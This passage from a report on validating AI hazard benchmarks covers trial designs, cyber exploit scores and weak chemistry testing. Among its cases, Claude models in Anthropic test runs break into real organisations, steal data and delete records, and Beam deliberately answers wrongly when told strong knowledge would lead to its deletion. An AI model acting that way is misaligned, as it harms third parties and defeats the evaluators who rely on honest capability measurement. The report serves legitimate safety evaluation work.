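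Each participant does all four steps, each under a different condition, with the order and combinations balanced across participants. This gives 160 results per condition, each from a different person. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 4 points. If each person used only one model for all four steps, the 160 results would come from 40 people. With a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, the standard error would rise to about 5.5 points. However, habits learned with one model can carry over to the next when participants switch, so the order has to be balanced.

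The study would take 3,200 sessions, compared with about 5,700 in the Active Site trial, though preparing ten conditions would add to the cost. Judges who don't know the condition should record several outcomes for each step:

| Point in the step | What to record | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the participant mentioned the important details | Poor use of the model |
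| Advice | Whether an expert considers the answer correct | Missing knowledge in the model |
| Choice | Whether the participant followed correct advice | Misunderstanding or lack of trust |
| Result | Whether the physical product met the standard | Manual skill, equipment or time |

The later records can only be interpreted alongside the earlier ones. For example, a low success rate among people who received and followed correct advice suggests that they lacked manual skill, but those people may also be more careful than the rest. Comparing randomly assigned conditions remains the best evidence of what a model contributes.

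Even this study would give only a rough estimate of how well the benchmark predicts success. If scores and success rates correlated 0.80 across the eight models, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.22 to 0.96. Raising the lower end to 0.50 would require about 16 models. The study could also test whether models that do badly on the items for one step help less on that step in particular. Results for the four steps are not independent within a model, however, so the sample would still be eight models, not 32.

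Later studies can add models if they keep the same steps, standards and type of participant. SecureBio reports that Active Site plans further trials, which could provide some of this data if participants used one assigned model at a time. Each new study should repeat the internet-only condition and at least one old model, because the comparison group may also change. Ordinary search pages now include AI answers, which the Active Site team had to block, and later participants may have learned more from models before the study.

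Researchers can test many more models by sending them the questions that novices asked in an earlier trial and having experts mark the advice. This needs no laboratory and could include dozens of models. But a novice who got a different first answer would have asked different follow-up questions, so the method works best for decisions that depend on a single exchange. It also measures only the quality of advice, so researchers would still need trials to measure how often good advice leads to success.

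## Cyber tests with some observable outcomes, chemical tests with few

A laboratory trial takes weeks to show whether a model's advice has any effect. In cybersecurity, a computer can often check within minutes whether a program has the flaw a model reports, or whether an attack works on an isolated copy of the program. Models have also broken into real organizations' systems, and criminals now use AI agents in their attacks. Cyber evaluators can therefore observe some outcomes that biology evaluators can't, although they can match few of them to a model's score. Chemistry is more like biology in this respect, and two developers' reports from 2026 describe much less thorough testing of it.

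### What cyber benchmarks count as success

Cybench, a cyber benchmark, has 40 challenges, each of which hides a piece of secret text called a flag. The model succeeds if it obtains the flag. In the tests for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable way to represent an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts at each challenge has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten, so it would score nearly as well as a model that never fails.

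*CyberGym* (2025) covers an earlier stage of an attack. The agent receives a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. The researchers also let agents search 431 open-source projects without pointing them to any flaw, and the agents found 25 previously unknown flaws. The study comes close to what validation requires because it includes both benchmark scores and an outcome outside the benchmark. To show that the scores predict the outcome, researchers would have to give many models the same budget and count each model's discoveries.

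To succeed in ExploitGym, an agent must read a protected flag, and an AI judge must confirm that it did so through the flaw named in the task. Wang and colleagues also repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on. The table shows how many of the 898 tasks each model completed.

| Model | Obtained the flag | Also used the intended flaw | Still succeeded against defences |
|---|---|---|---|
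| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The gap between the top two models depends heavily on the column. GPT-5.5 is 7 percent behind Mythos Preview in flags and 24 percent behind in attacks through the intended flaw, and it completed fewer than half as many tasks against defences. Wang and colleagues use the middle column, attacks through the intended flaw, as their main result because it allows a controlled comparison and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the number of flags is arguably a closer proxy for harm.

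The judges' decisions seem accurate enough. Two researchers examined 58 attacks, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their decisions on all 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56, and both times it was wrong, it accepted an attack that had used a different flaw. Only the Claude judge marked the results for Mythos Preview. If it made this error at the same rate on those results, about five of the 157 successes are wrong, too few to change the order of the models.

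The share of possible attacks that a model can carry out is harder to determine. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and Wang and colleagues do not have a working solution for every task. Mythos Preview completed 17 percent of all the tasks but 66 percent of the 239 that at least one model solved. Each model also had only one two-hour attempt per task. When given six hours, Mythos Preview was still completing new tasks well after the second hour, so its score is a lower limit on what it can do.

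All these results come from models without the developers' usual filters. GPT-5.5 completed 120 tasks under these conditions, but when Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, it made no progress towards an attack on any task. The number of tasks the model can complete therefore depends on whether the user can get past the filters.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Real events can validate a benchmark only if investigators know which model was involved, how often it failed and what damage followed, and can separate the model's contribution from that of safeguards and human skill. A series of accidents at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions.

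Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during six test runs. The models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the models' behaviour and disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

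Anthropic knows which model acted in each run, and no person was steering the attacks. The models had their safety training but not the safeguards that released versions have. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials it stole. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

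These incidents are much better documented than most crimes, but they can't show whether a benchmark score predicts success. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, but it missed others, including the run that contained the fourth incident. A success rate would have to be based only on the runs in which a model attacked a real system. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company, but those scans wouldn't count as attacks.

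The methods were also too simple to separate strong models from weak ones. According to Anthropic's first account, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Less capable models might have succeeded too if they had tried.

The models' willingness to continue also mattered. An internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, while Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to believe it was in a simulation. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. In a simulated version of Mythos 5's task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A test of hacking ability isn't designed to predict such differences.

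Anthropic also found that the filters on another of its models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A validation study comparing ability scores with damage would therefore have to record how willing each model was to act and which safeguards it had.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said that the security firm Calif had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI.

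A named model and a confirmed flaw are a good start, but the result also depended on people. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how Calif worked on an earlier flaw. The firm pairs frontier models with human experts and publishes whatever they find. Because these publications record successes, researchers comparing models would also need to know which searches found nothing, how long each search took and what the experts contributed.

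The damage is just as hard to connect to the model's score. Many website operators took their services offline, but Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that the shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the model's ability may have prevented more harm than the shutdowns caused. People can use the same skill to fix flaws or to exploit them, so a higher score doesn't always mean more harm.

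### Attacks by criminals

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the most direct evidence of harm. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, which let AI agents run security tools on their own. Developers originally built this software to test defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses are new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

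The NCSC names six frameworks but no models, saying only that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework can work with several models, so knowing the framework isn't enough to look up a benchmark score. The NCSC also describes the current attacks as noisy and easy to detect. Quieter attacks, perhaps by better models, are more likely to be missing from its evidence.

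Even a close look at an attacker's code may not show which AI model helped write it. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes a program that criminals used to attack a previously unknown flaw. Google's researchers concluded that AI had probably helped write the program, because it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. They don't believe that Google's own model, Gemini, was involved, but any other capable model could have been.

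### Ability and the amount of harm

One confirmed success is enough to show that an ability exists, and by that standard the evidence for cyber abilities is strong. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models recently solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range, a simulated network in which the designers had planted no flaw. This result makes it hard to argue that benchmark successes are only an artefact of artificial puzzles.

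Predicting the amount of harm takes much more evidence. Researchers would have to show that higher-scoring models are followed by more damage, after allowing for how many people use each model and for what. The events of 2026 suggest that this relation is loose. Wang and colleagues published their results in May, but on 22 September Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers had been issuing patches since a government warning in June. The rise in attacks that the NCSC later described came with cheap models and ready-made frameworks. Part of the delay may reflect the time victims take to notice and report attacks, but the best available score had risen well before the reported harm did.

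The US cyber agency CISA reached a similar conclusion to the NCSC's. Zurier (2026) summarizes its alert in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. According to the alert, the frameworks speed up attacks and let attackers reach more organizations, but they don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

The number of attacks can matter more than the success rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expensive model breaks into 10 percent of the organizations it attacks, and criminals can afford to attack 500, so they get into 50. A cheap model succeeds only 2 percent of the time, but criminals use it against 10,000 organizations and get into 200. The expensive model would rank higher on a benchmark, although the cheap one leads to four times as many break-ins. A developer who wants to forecast harm has to consider price and availability along with the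 score.

### A study with newly disclosed flaws

Researchers could test the more modest claim that models with higher benchmark scores succeed more often against flaws that became public after the models were trained. A possible study would run each of 12 models three times on each of 60 flaws.

The researchers should choose the flaws by a fixed rule, such as every serious flaw that a listed set of open-source projects discloses over six months. If they picked flaws that an AI had discovered, the model that found them would have an advantage. They should wait until a fix is available, work on isolated copies of the old version, and keep any working attacks private.

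The models must not see the repair, because comparing the old and new code can reveal the flaw. When the security researcher Adam Kues used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search the website software WordPress for flaws, he told the model not to consult change logs, the project's history or the internet, Cyber Security News reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes the complete, working attack that resulted, which combined two flaws. A model can ignore an instruction, so it is safer to delete the change logs and disconnect the model from the internet. Anthropic's accidents show that researchers should test the isolation themselves before the first run.

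Researchers should test separately whether a model can find a flaw and whether it can exploit one, because a model could be good at one and poor at the other, and a combined result would hide this. In the first task, the model gets only the code and has to find the flaw. In the second, it gets a description of the flaw and has to build a working attack, as in ExploitGym. Judges who don't know which model they are assessing should confirm the successes. The researchers should also record every failure, refusal and timeout, and every attack that uses a flaw other than the intended one.

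A small version of the first task already exists. PentesterLab (2026) describes how Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted methods on a then-unpublished flaw in a network management program. One autonomous agent had not found it after almost 12 hours. Recording misses is the right practice, but a single flaw can't show which model is generally better.

The cost would be moderate. Each task needs 2,160 runs (12 × 60 × 3). At GPT-5.5's average cost of $34.55 per task on ExploitGym, the runs would cost about $75,000 for each of the two tasks, plus the experts' time. A sufficiently large biology trial costs millions.

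Four of the seven models in the table above completed fewer than 2 percent of ExploitGym's tasks. On 60 flaws of similar difficulty, each would be expected to succeed on about one or none, so their ranking would be mostly luck. The study should therefore include easier flaws and mostly capable models. It could also give partial credit for intermediate stages of an attack, which ExploitGym doesn't measure.

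As in the laboratory trials, the sample size for the main result is the number of models. If benchmark scores and success rates correlate at 0.90 across 12 unrelated models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97, which is narrow enough to distinguish a useful benchmark from a useless one. The researchers should also check whether a general ability score predicts success equally well, because the cyber benchmark would add little if it did.

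Two smaller experiments could measure what the main study leaves out. Running some of the models with their usual filters would show how much of their ability an ordinary user can still access. Having security professionals work on some of the flaws with and without a model would show how much of a result like the PHP discovery comes from human skill.

A strong correlation would support reading the score as a measure of the ability to attack unfamiliar software, but it wouldn't show what happens when a company defends itself. Meta acknowledges that its tests lack monitoring, defenders who respond and realistic company networks. Researchers can build such networks and measure how far each model gets before the defenders notice it. The models could rank differently on this measure, since an agent that succeeds by trying everything very quickly is also the easiest to detect.

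### Chemical tests

Chemical attacks have a longer history than biological attacks. The Tokyo subway attack, for example, can inform a threat scenario, but it happened decades before a language model could have helped anyone, so there is no model score to compare it with.

The 408 multiple-choice questions in the chemistry part of WMDP cover general chemistry, synthesis, obtaining materials, purification, analysis, deployment and ways around controls. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 58.6 to 78.2 percent for a group of open models, with Beam at 62.4. The report correctly states that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability".

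Low scores also need careful interpretation. Beam's 62.4 percent in chemistry is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, although Reflection describes the score as a limited capability. Reflection gave the models each question with the four options and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason or write an answer. On the biology tests, the models used their highest reasoning setting. Beam might do considerably better in chemistry under those conditions.

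Reflection tested biology much more extensively than chemistry. For biology, it reports four knowledge tests, two agent tasks, a refusal test and a planning trial with 20 people. For chemistry, WMDP is the only capability test in the chapter, though Reflection also considered refusals and outside assessments before it rated the chemical risk as limited. That rating means Beam adds little to what comparable open models already offer, which is a weaker claim than saying Beam couldn't help with an attack. Beam's fairly low rank on WMDP gives the weaker claim some support, provided the test measures knowledge that matters.

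Meta's report has a similar gap. It assesses chemical and biological risks together, and one outcome it considers is the spread of chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. But WMDP is the only listed test that names chemistry, and the others mainly concern biology. A model's weakness in virology is poor evidence that it is also weak in chemistry, so the tests support Meta's conclusion much better for biological risks than for chemical ones.

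Evaluators could improve on this quickly, because most of the checks used in biology work in the same way for chemistry.

| Check | What evaluators can do with the present questions | What a stronger check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | Sort the 408 questions by step and kind of ability | Tasks on troubleshooting and design |
| Shortcuts | Hide the questions and see how often models still choose correctly | Written answers and experts to mark them |
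| Convergent evidence | Repeat the questions with written answers | The same models' scores on a separately written practical test |
| Discriminant evidence | Compare the scores with general ability and ordinary chemistry | Models trained with and without text on dangerous chemistry |
| Criterion evidence | Nothing | Success rates of people working with different models |

The first four checks can start with public questions and need few resources. With 408 questions, the 95 percent margin for Beam's score is just under 5 points, so the gap of almost 16 points between Beam and the leading model is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The discriminant check deserves particular attention because Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on these questions closely follows general capability.

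A new test of practical chemistry could follow the design of the virology tests. Chemists would describe failed preparations of harmless substances and ask the model for the cause. This would fill part of the gap in coverage and add a second test for the convergent check. The question writers should come from a different group than WMDP's.

Researchers could also run a trial with people. Beginners would each use one of several models to prepare a harmless substance in a teaching laboratory, while chemists supervised and intervened only for safety. Such a trial would have a statistical advantage over the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few people completed the whole workflow. Chemists can measure the amount and purity of each person's product, so even partial success would provide information.

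Suppose a model raises the average result by half a standard deviation and the results follow a bell curve. A trial that compares the measured amounts needs about 63 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers record only whether each person met a standard that 10 percent meet without the model, they need about 150 per group. The advantage of comparing amounts shrinks if many participants produce nothing, because the results then no longer follow a bell curve. In Reflection's planning trial in biology, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Researchers should therefore try the task on a few beginners first and make it easier if most of them fail completely.

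The harmless substance should require the same kinds of laboratory work as the step in the threat scenario, and chemists with access to the hazardous details would have to confirm the similarity without publishing those details. Even then, the trial would leave out the controls on materials and the risk of accidental poisoning that an attacker faces.

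## Writing and judging the validity argument

These checks give a developer separate results, such as a coverage table, a choices-only score, some intervals and correlations, and perhaps a small trial. Someone still has to decide whether together they justify a claim about the model. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, advises test users to write out every inference from the answers to the final claim, with the assumptions behind each one. They can then judge whether the argument is complete and each step plausible.

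### From answers to a decision

For a hazard benchmark, the argument has four links.

| Link | Assumption | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The marks reflect what the model can do on these questions | For a high score, cues or leaked answers; for a low one, refusals or weak elicitation |
| Generalization: from the score to similar tasks | The questions are a fair and large enough sample | The model was lucky or unlucky with the questions |
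| Extrapolation: from similar tasks to ability outside the test | Success on questions carries over to real problems and real users | The score reflects general ability or skill at the format |
| Decision: from ability to action | The threshold marks the point where the action becomes right | Something other than this ability limits what attackers can do |

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, training and computing effort that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance.

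*Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) divides school assessment into eight links. The first link, which comes before scoring, is how the teacher gives the test. It matters because pupils who don't try or don't understand the task score below their ability. For AI models, this link would include refusals and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. Crooks and colleagues advise designers of new tests to work through the links in reverse order. A hazard evaluator doing this would decide which safeguard depends on the result before writing any questions.

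Strengthening one link in a validity argument can weaken another. If an evaluator gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, the scores become more consistent. But they also apply to a narrower situation, so they are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with better prompts.

### One claim in two versions

Suppose virologists average 50 percent on a 100-question multiple-choice test, and a developer defines expert-level ability as matching that average. The developer wants to claim that a model lacks expert-level virology troubleshooting ability.

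The model scores 36 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 27 to 46, so an unlucky set of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. But the model refused 20 questions, which the developer counted as wrong. If it could have answered all of them correctly, it would have scored 56 percent. The developer tests a version without safety training, tries better prompts, and gets 38 percent with no refusals (interval 29 to 48). That removes the most obvious rival explanation, that refusals hid the model's ability. Nobody can prove that they have found the best prompt, however, and SecureBio notes that ruling out an ability this way is only as good as the elicitation behind it.

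The next problem is coverage, because 90 of the questions concern one group of laboratory methods and only 10 concern another. The model answered 31 of the 90 and 7 of the 10 correctly. The confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from 40 to 89 percent, so the model may well match the experts on the second group, and the developer can defend the claim only for the first.

Suppose a different model scores 66 percent (interval 56 to 75), and the developer claims that "this model has expert-level virology troubleshooting ability". Cues and leaked answers threaten this claim because they could have raised the score, whereas refusals and weak prompts could only have lowered it. With the questions hidden and the options reordered several times, the model picks the right answer to 30 questions every time. With the questions visible, it gets 28 of those 30 right, but only 38 of the other 70 (54 percent,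 interval 43 to 65). Virologists average 49 percent on those 70, so the model's lead shrinks from 16 points to 5, and it may not match the experts.

The developer then asks virologists to write 50 new questions without answer options. Other virologists average 40 percent on them, and the model gets 31 right (62 percent, interval 48 to 74). Cues in the options can't explain this result, nor can leaked answers if the questions stayed private. The gap in coverage also matters less here, because a model that matches experts on one group of methods can already help someone who uses those methods. The developer only has to name them.

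The same fault can weaken one version of the claim and strengthen the other. A low score is more convincing if the model did badly despite a test full of cues, and a high score is more convincing if it did well despite poor prompts. Neither version yet shows whether the model would help a person whose experiment has failed.

### Unequal errors and weak links

If the developer wrongly concludes that the model has the ability, virologists lose some legitimate help and the release may be delayed. If the developer wrongly concludes that the model lacks the ability, dangerous people may get expert advice, and the developer can't take back any weights it has published.

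Suppose the second error is 50 times as bad as the first, and p is the probability that the model has the ability. Safeguards are worthwhile if 50p is greater than 1 − p, which holds when p is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. The developer should therefore add safeguards on fairly weak evidence of the ability, and should be about 98 percent confident that the model lacks it before leaving them out. The ratio of 50 is invented, and a ratio of 4 would lower the required confidence to 80 percent, so a developer should state the ratio it uses.

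Few arguments can reach 98 percent, because every link has to hold. Suppose an evaluator gives three links a 95 percent chance each of holding and the fourth a 50 percent chance. If the links are independent, the whole argument has a 43 percent chance of holding (0.95³ × 0.5). Raising the three strong links to 99 percent increases this only to 49 percent, while raising the weak one to 80 percent increases it to 69 percent. Whether or not the links are independent, the argument can't be more probable than its weakest link. Crooks and colleagues suspect that evaluators often work on the wrong link, because precision is easier to calculate than the step from the benchmark to the real world.

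When a validity argument fails, the test no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, and separate evidence, such as a trial with people, may support it. More checks of one link in the argument are much less useful if a different link is the weak one.

### What benchmark authors report

Two large reviews examined the extent to which benchmark papers make validity arguments. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Of those, 78 percent defined what they measured, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 percent of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting.

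The half of the articles that offered evidence of validity includes some whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat uncertain. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Because the review covers conference papers, it may miss tests that companies develop and publish without peer review.

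The eight recommendations ask authors to:

- define the ability
- measure nothing else
- sample tasks that represent it
- disclose reused material
- prepare for leaks
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

Error analysis is the easiest evidence for hazard evaluators to overlook. A model's errors on virology questions support the intended interpretation of its score if they come from misdiagnosing experiments, but count against that interpretation if they come from misreading the answer format.

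Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026) and compared them with safety engineering practice. They found that 81 percent test only known risks that the designers defined in advance, and 79 percent rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 34 percent specify which risks they cover. While 94 percent acknowledge uncertainty, they usually do so in a disclaimer. Just 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

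Many of these benchmarks test behaviour, such as bias or giving in to manipulative prompts, so the percentages may not hold for tests of hazardous ability. For the same reason, some of the ten recommendations apply to those tests better than others. Documenting blind spots, recording the exact test conditions and reporting uncertainty make sense for a virology test. Yu and colleagues also recommend combining failure rates with how often people make harmful requests. In their illustration, systems with similar scores then differ about tenfold in implied risk, but nobody has that frequency for biological attacks. Their idea of a safety margin is more useful here. It treats the measured result as a lower bound and adds an allowance for whatever the test missed.

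### Meta's argument for Code World Model

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), Meta found that CWM performs at or below the level of similar open models on the company's biology and chemistry tests. Meta infers from this that releasing the model is "unlikely to lead to additional risk of catastrophic outcomes". This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available.

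It takes a less rigorous test to support a marginal claim, that a model adds little to what is already available, than a claim that the model lacks an ability. On the VCT, CWM scored slightly above the virologists, so its score would not support a claim that it lacks expert-level ability. But gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download, scored about 17 points higher than CWM. A flaw that raises both scores equally doesn't affect this comparison, and the gap is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

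Elicitation is a weaker part of the argument. Meta tried several prompts and allowed long answers, but it did not retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. But one expert could retrain an open model and share the result with everyone else. Retraining would defeat the marginal claim only if it helped CWM more than its competitors. Whether it would is uncertain, but CWM is cheaper to retrain than Qwen3-Coder because it has 32 billion parameters rather than 480 billion. Meta says it intends to explore tests that involve retraining in future.

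The step to real-world ability is even weaker. Meta lists "benchmark coverage and construct validity" among its limitations for both cyber and biology, which is more candid than most developers' reports. But its conclusion refers to catastrophic outcomes and isn't hedged to reflect this limitation. The evidence supports only the conclusion that CWM showed no advantage over existing open models on these tests.

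### Reflection's argument for Beam

Reflection also makes a claim about marginal risk in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026, where it calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Beam scored far above the virologists on the VCT, but its narrow first place on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test is not evidence of a real advantage over other open models.

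After nearly every test, Reflection explains what the result doesn't establish. It also read the transcripts of Beam's agent tasks and found that Beam had searched for grading files without finding anything useful, which removes one possible reason for an inflated score. But Reflection's own biology tests don't include retraining. There is also some evidence that Beam can hide what it knows. When Reflection told it that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, Beam deliberately gave wrong answers often enough for a monitoring model to detect them with high accuracy. Nothing suggests that Beam did this in the biology tests, but applying the same monitor to them would make the low scores more convincing.

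Three of Reflection's inferences go further than the evidence for them:

- **The planning trial.** Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to write a laboratory plan in five hours. Reflection concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". There was no group without a model, but this matters less than it seems for Beam. Nine of its ten users scored zero, and a model can't have added more than its users achieved. The sample is the bigger problem, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent. One Kimi user scored 56, and without an unaided group nobody can tell how much of that came from the model. The trial also reveals little about people with some laboratory training.

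- **Chemistry.** Reflection concludes that Beam's knowledge remains "at the level of general, publicly available science". It cites its own tests and an outside evaluation. But its one chemistry knowledge test, WMDP, leaves out the most sensitive questions, so it can't show where a model's knowledge stops.

- **Cyber.** Beam solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of the medium ones, but few of the hard ones. Reflection admits that its agent software was not tuned for security and that better software could raise the score materially. It argues that the drop from medium to hard is too large for this to change its conclusion. But it measured that drop with the same software, and long, difficult challenges are where better software might help most. Repeating the unsolved challenges with specialised software would test this.

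Both developers' decisions also depend on a moving baseline. Suppose a new open model can score up to 3 points above the best existing one and the difference still counts as immaterial. Ten releases could then raise the best score by 30 points, even though each developer correctly reported an immaterial change. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed threshold or with the models available on a fixed date.

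### Weak evidence now or stronger evidence later

Critics of safety benchmarks consider this kind of reasoning dangerous. Yu and colleagues argue that current benchmarks are not enough to show that a system is safe to deploy, and warn that good results can create a false sense of security. They describe a chain of proxies in which designers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

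SecureBio accepts much of this criticism. It lists weak validity, leaks and poor elicitation among the faults of evaluations, and adds that a company could suppress its model's score on a hazard test while the underlying ability kept growing. But it argues that evaluations are the best cheap, comparable and repeatable evidence. It likens them to laboratory experiments in drug development, which are better than reasoning from theory and far cheaper than clinical trials. New models come out too often for large trials to keep up, so people who dismiss evaluations altogether are asking for evidence the field can't produce in time, and they rarely consider the risks of waiting for it. SecureBio develops such tests, so it has an interest in their use, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting its own tests.

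The critics and SecureBio are mostly worried about different errors. The critics' case is strongest against removing safeguards because of a low score, while SecureBio's is strongest for adding them because of a high score, since waiting for a trial would leave users exposed to the risk. A developer can accept both arguments by adding safeguards when a benchmark score is high and requiring better evidence before relaxing them.

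This policy becomes less informative as models improve. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the experts on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, so a threshold at expert level would flag all of them. Developers would then have to choose between applying safeguards to all capable models and running trials that could show which ones need them, and they couldn't make that choice from benchmark results alone.

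### A one-page reporting form

A developer should fill in a separate form for each claim, because a score can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. Salaudeen and colleagues show this with a science test. They list three increasingly ambitious claims and rate each kind of evidence for each claim as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient. They call these ratings subjective, so the form below asks for results that readers can judge for themselves. A developer that skips an entry should explain why, as Bean and colleagues recommend for their checklist.

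The example is the narrower version of the claim that a model lacks expert-level ability.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim | The ability, the comparison and the decision that depends on it | The model is below expert level at troubleshooting one group of virology methods, so it needs no extra biological safeguards |
| Coverage | Items for each step and kind of ability, including empty cells | 90 questions on these methods; the claim excludes all others |
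| Shortcuts | Choices-only accuracy, signs of leaks, and scores without flagged items | 27 percent from the options alone, close to chance; no sign of leaks |
| Precision | Score, interval, number of runs, refusals and test conditions | 34 percent (25 to 45); virologists 50 percent; one run, no refusals, several prompts |
| Agreement | Results on a differently designed test of the same ability | 22 percent on 50 written-answer questions; virologists 40 percent |
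| Distinctness | Whether the score adds anything to general ability | Not tested, because the claim doesn't depend on why the model scores low |
| Outside predictions | Predictions about people or laboratory work, with the results | None tested |
| Unresolved rivals | Explanations that could still overturn the claim, and what would test them | Retraining or better tools might raise the score; nobody has tried either |

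In this case, a reviewer should accept the statement about the test scores but reject the decision to leave out safeguards. Weak elicitation could still explain the scores, and it is the main threat to any claim that a model lacks an ability. The developer could test for it by retraining a copy of the model on harmless virology and running the same 90 questions again.
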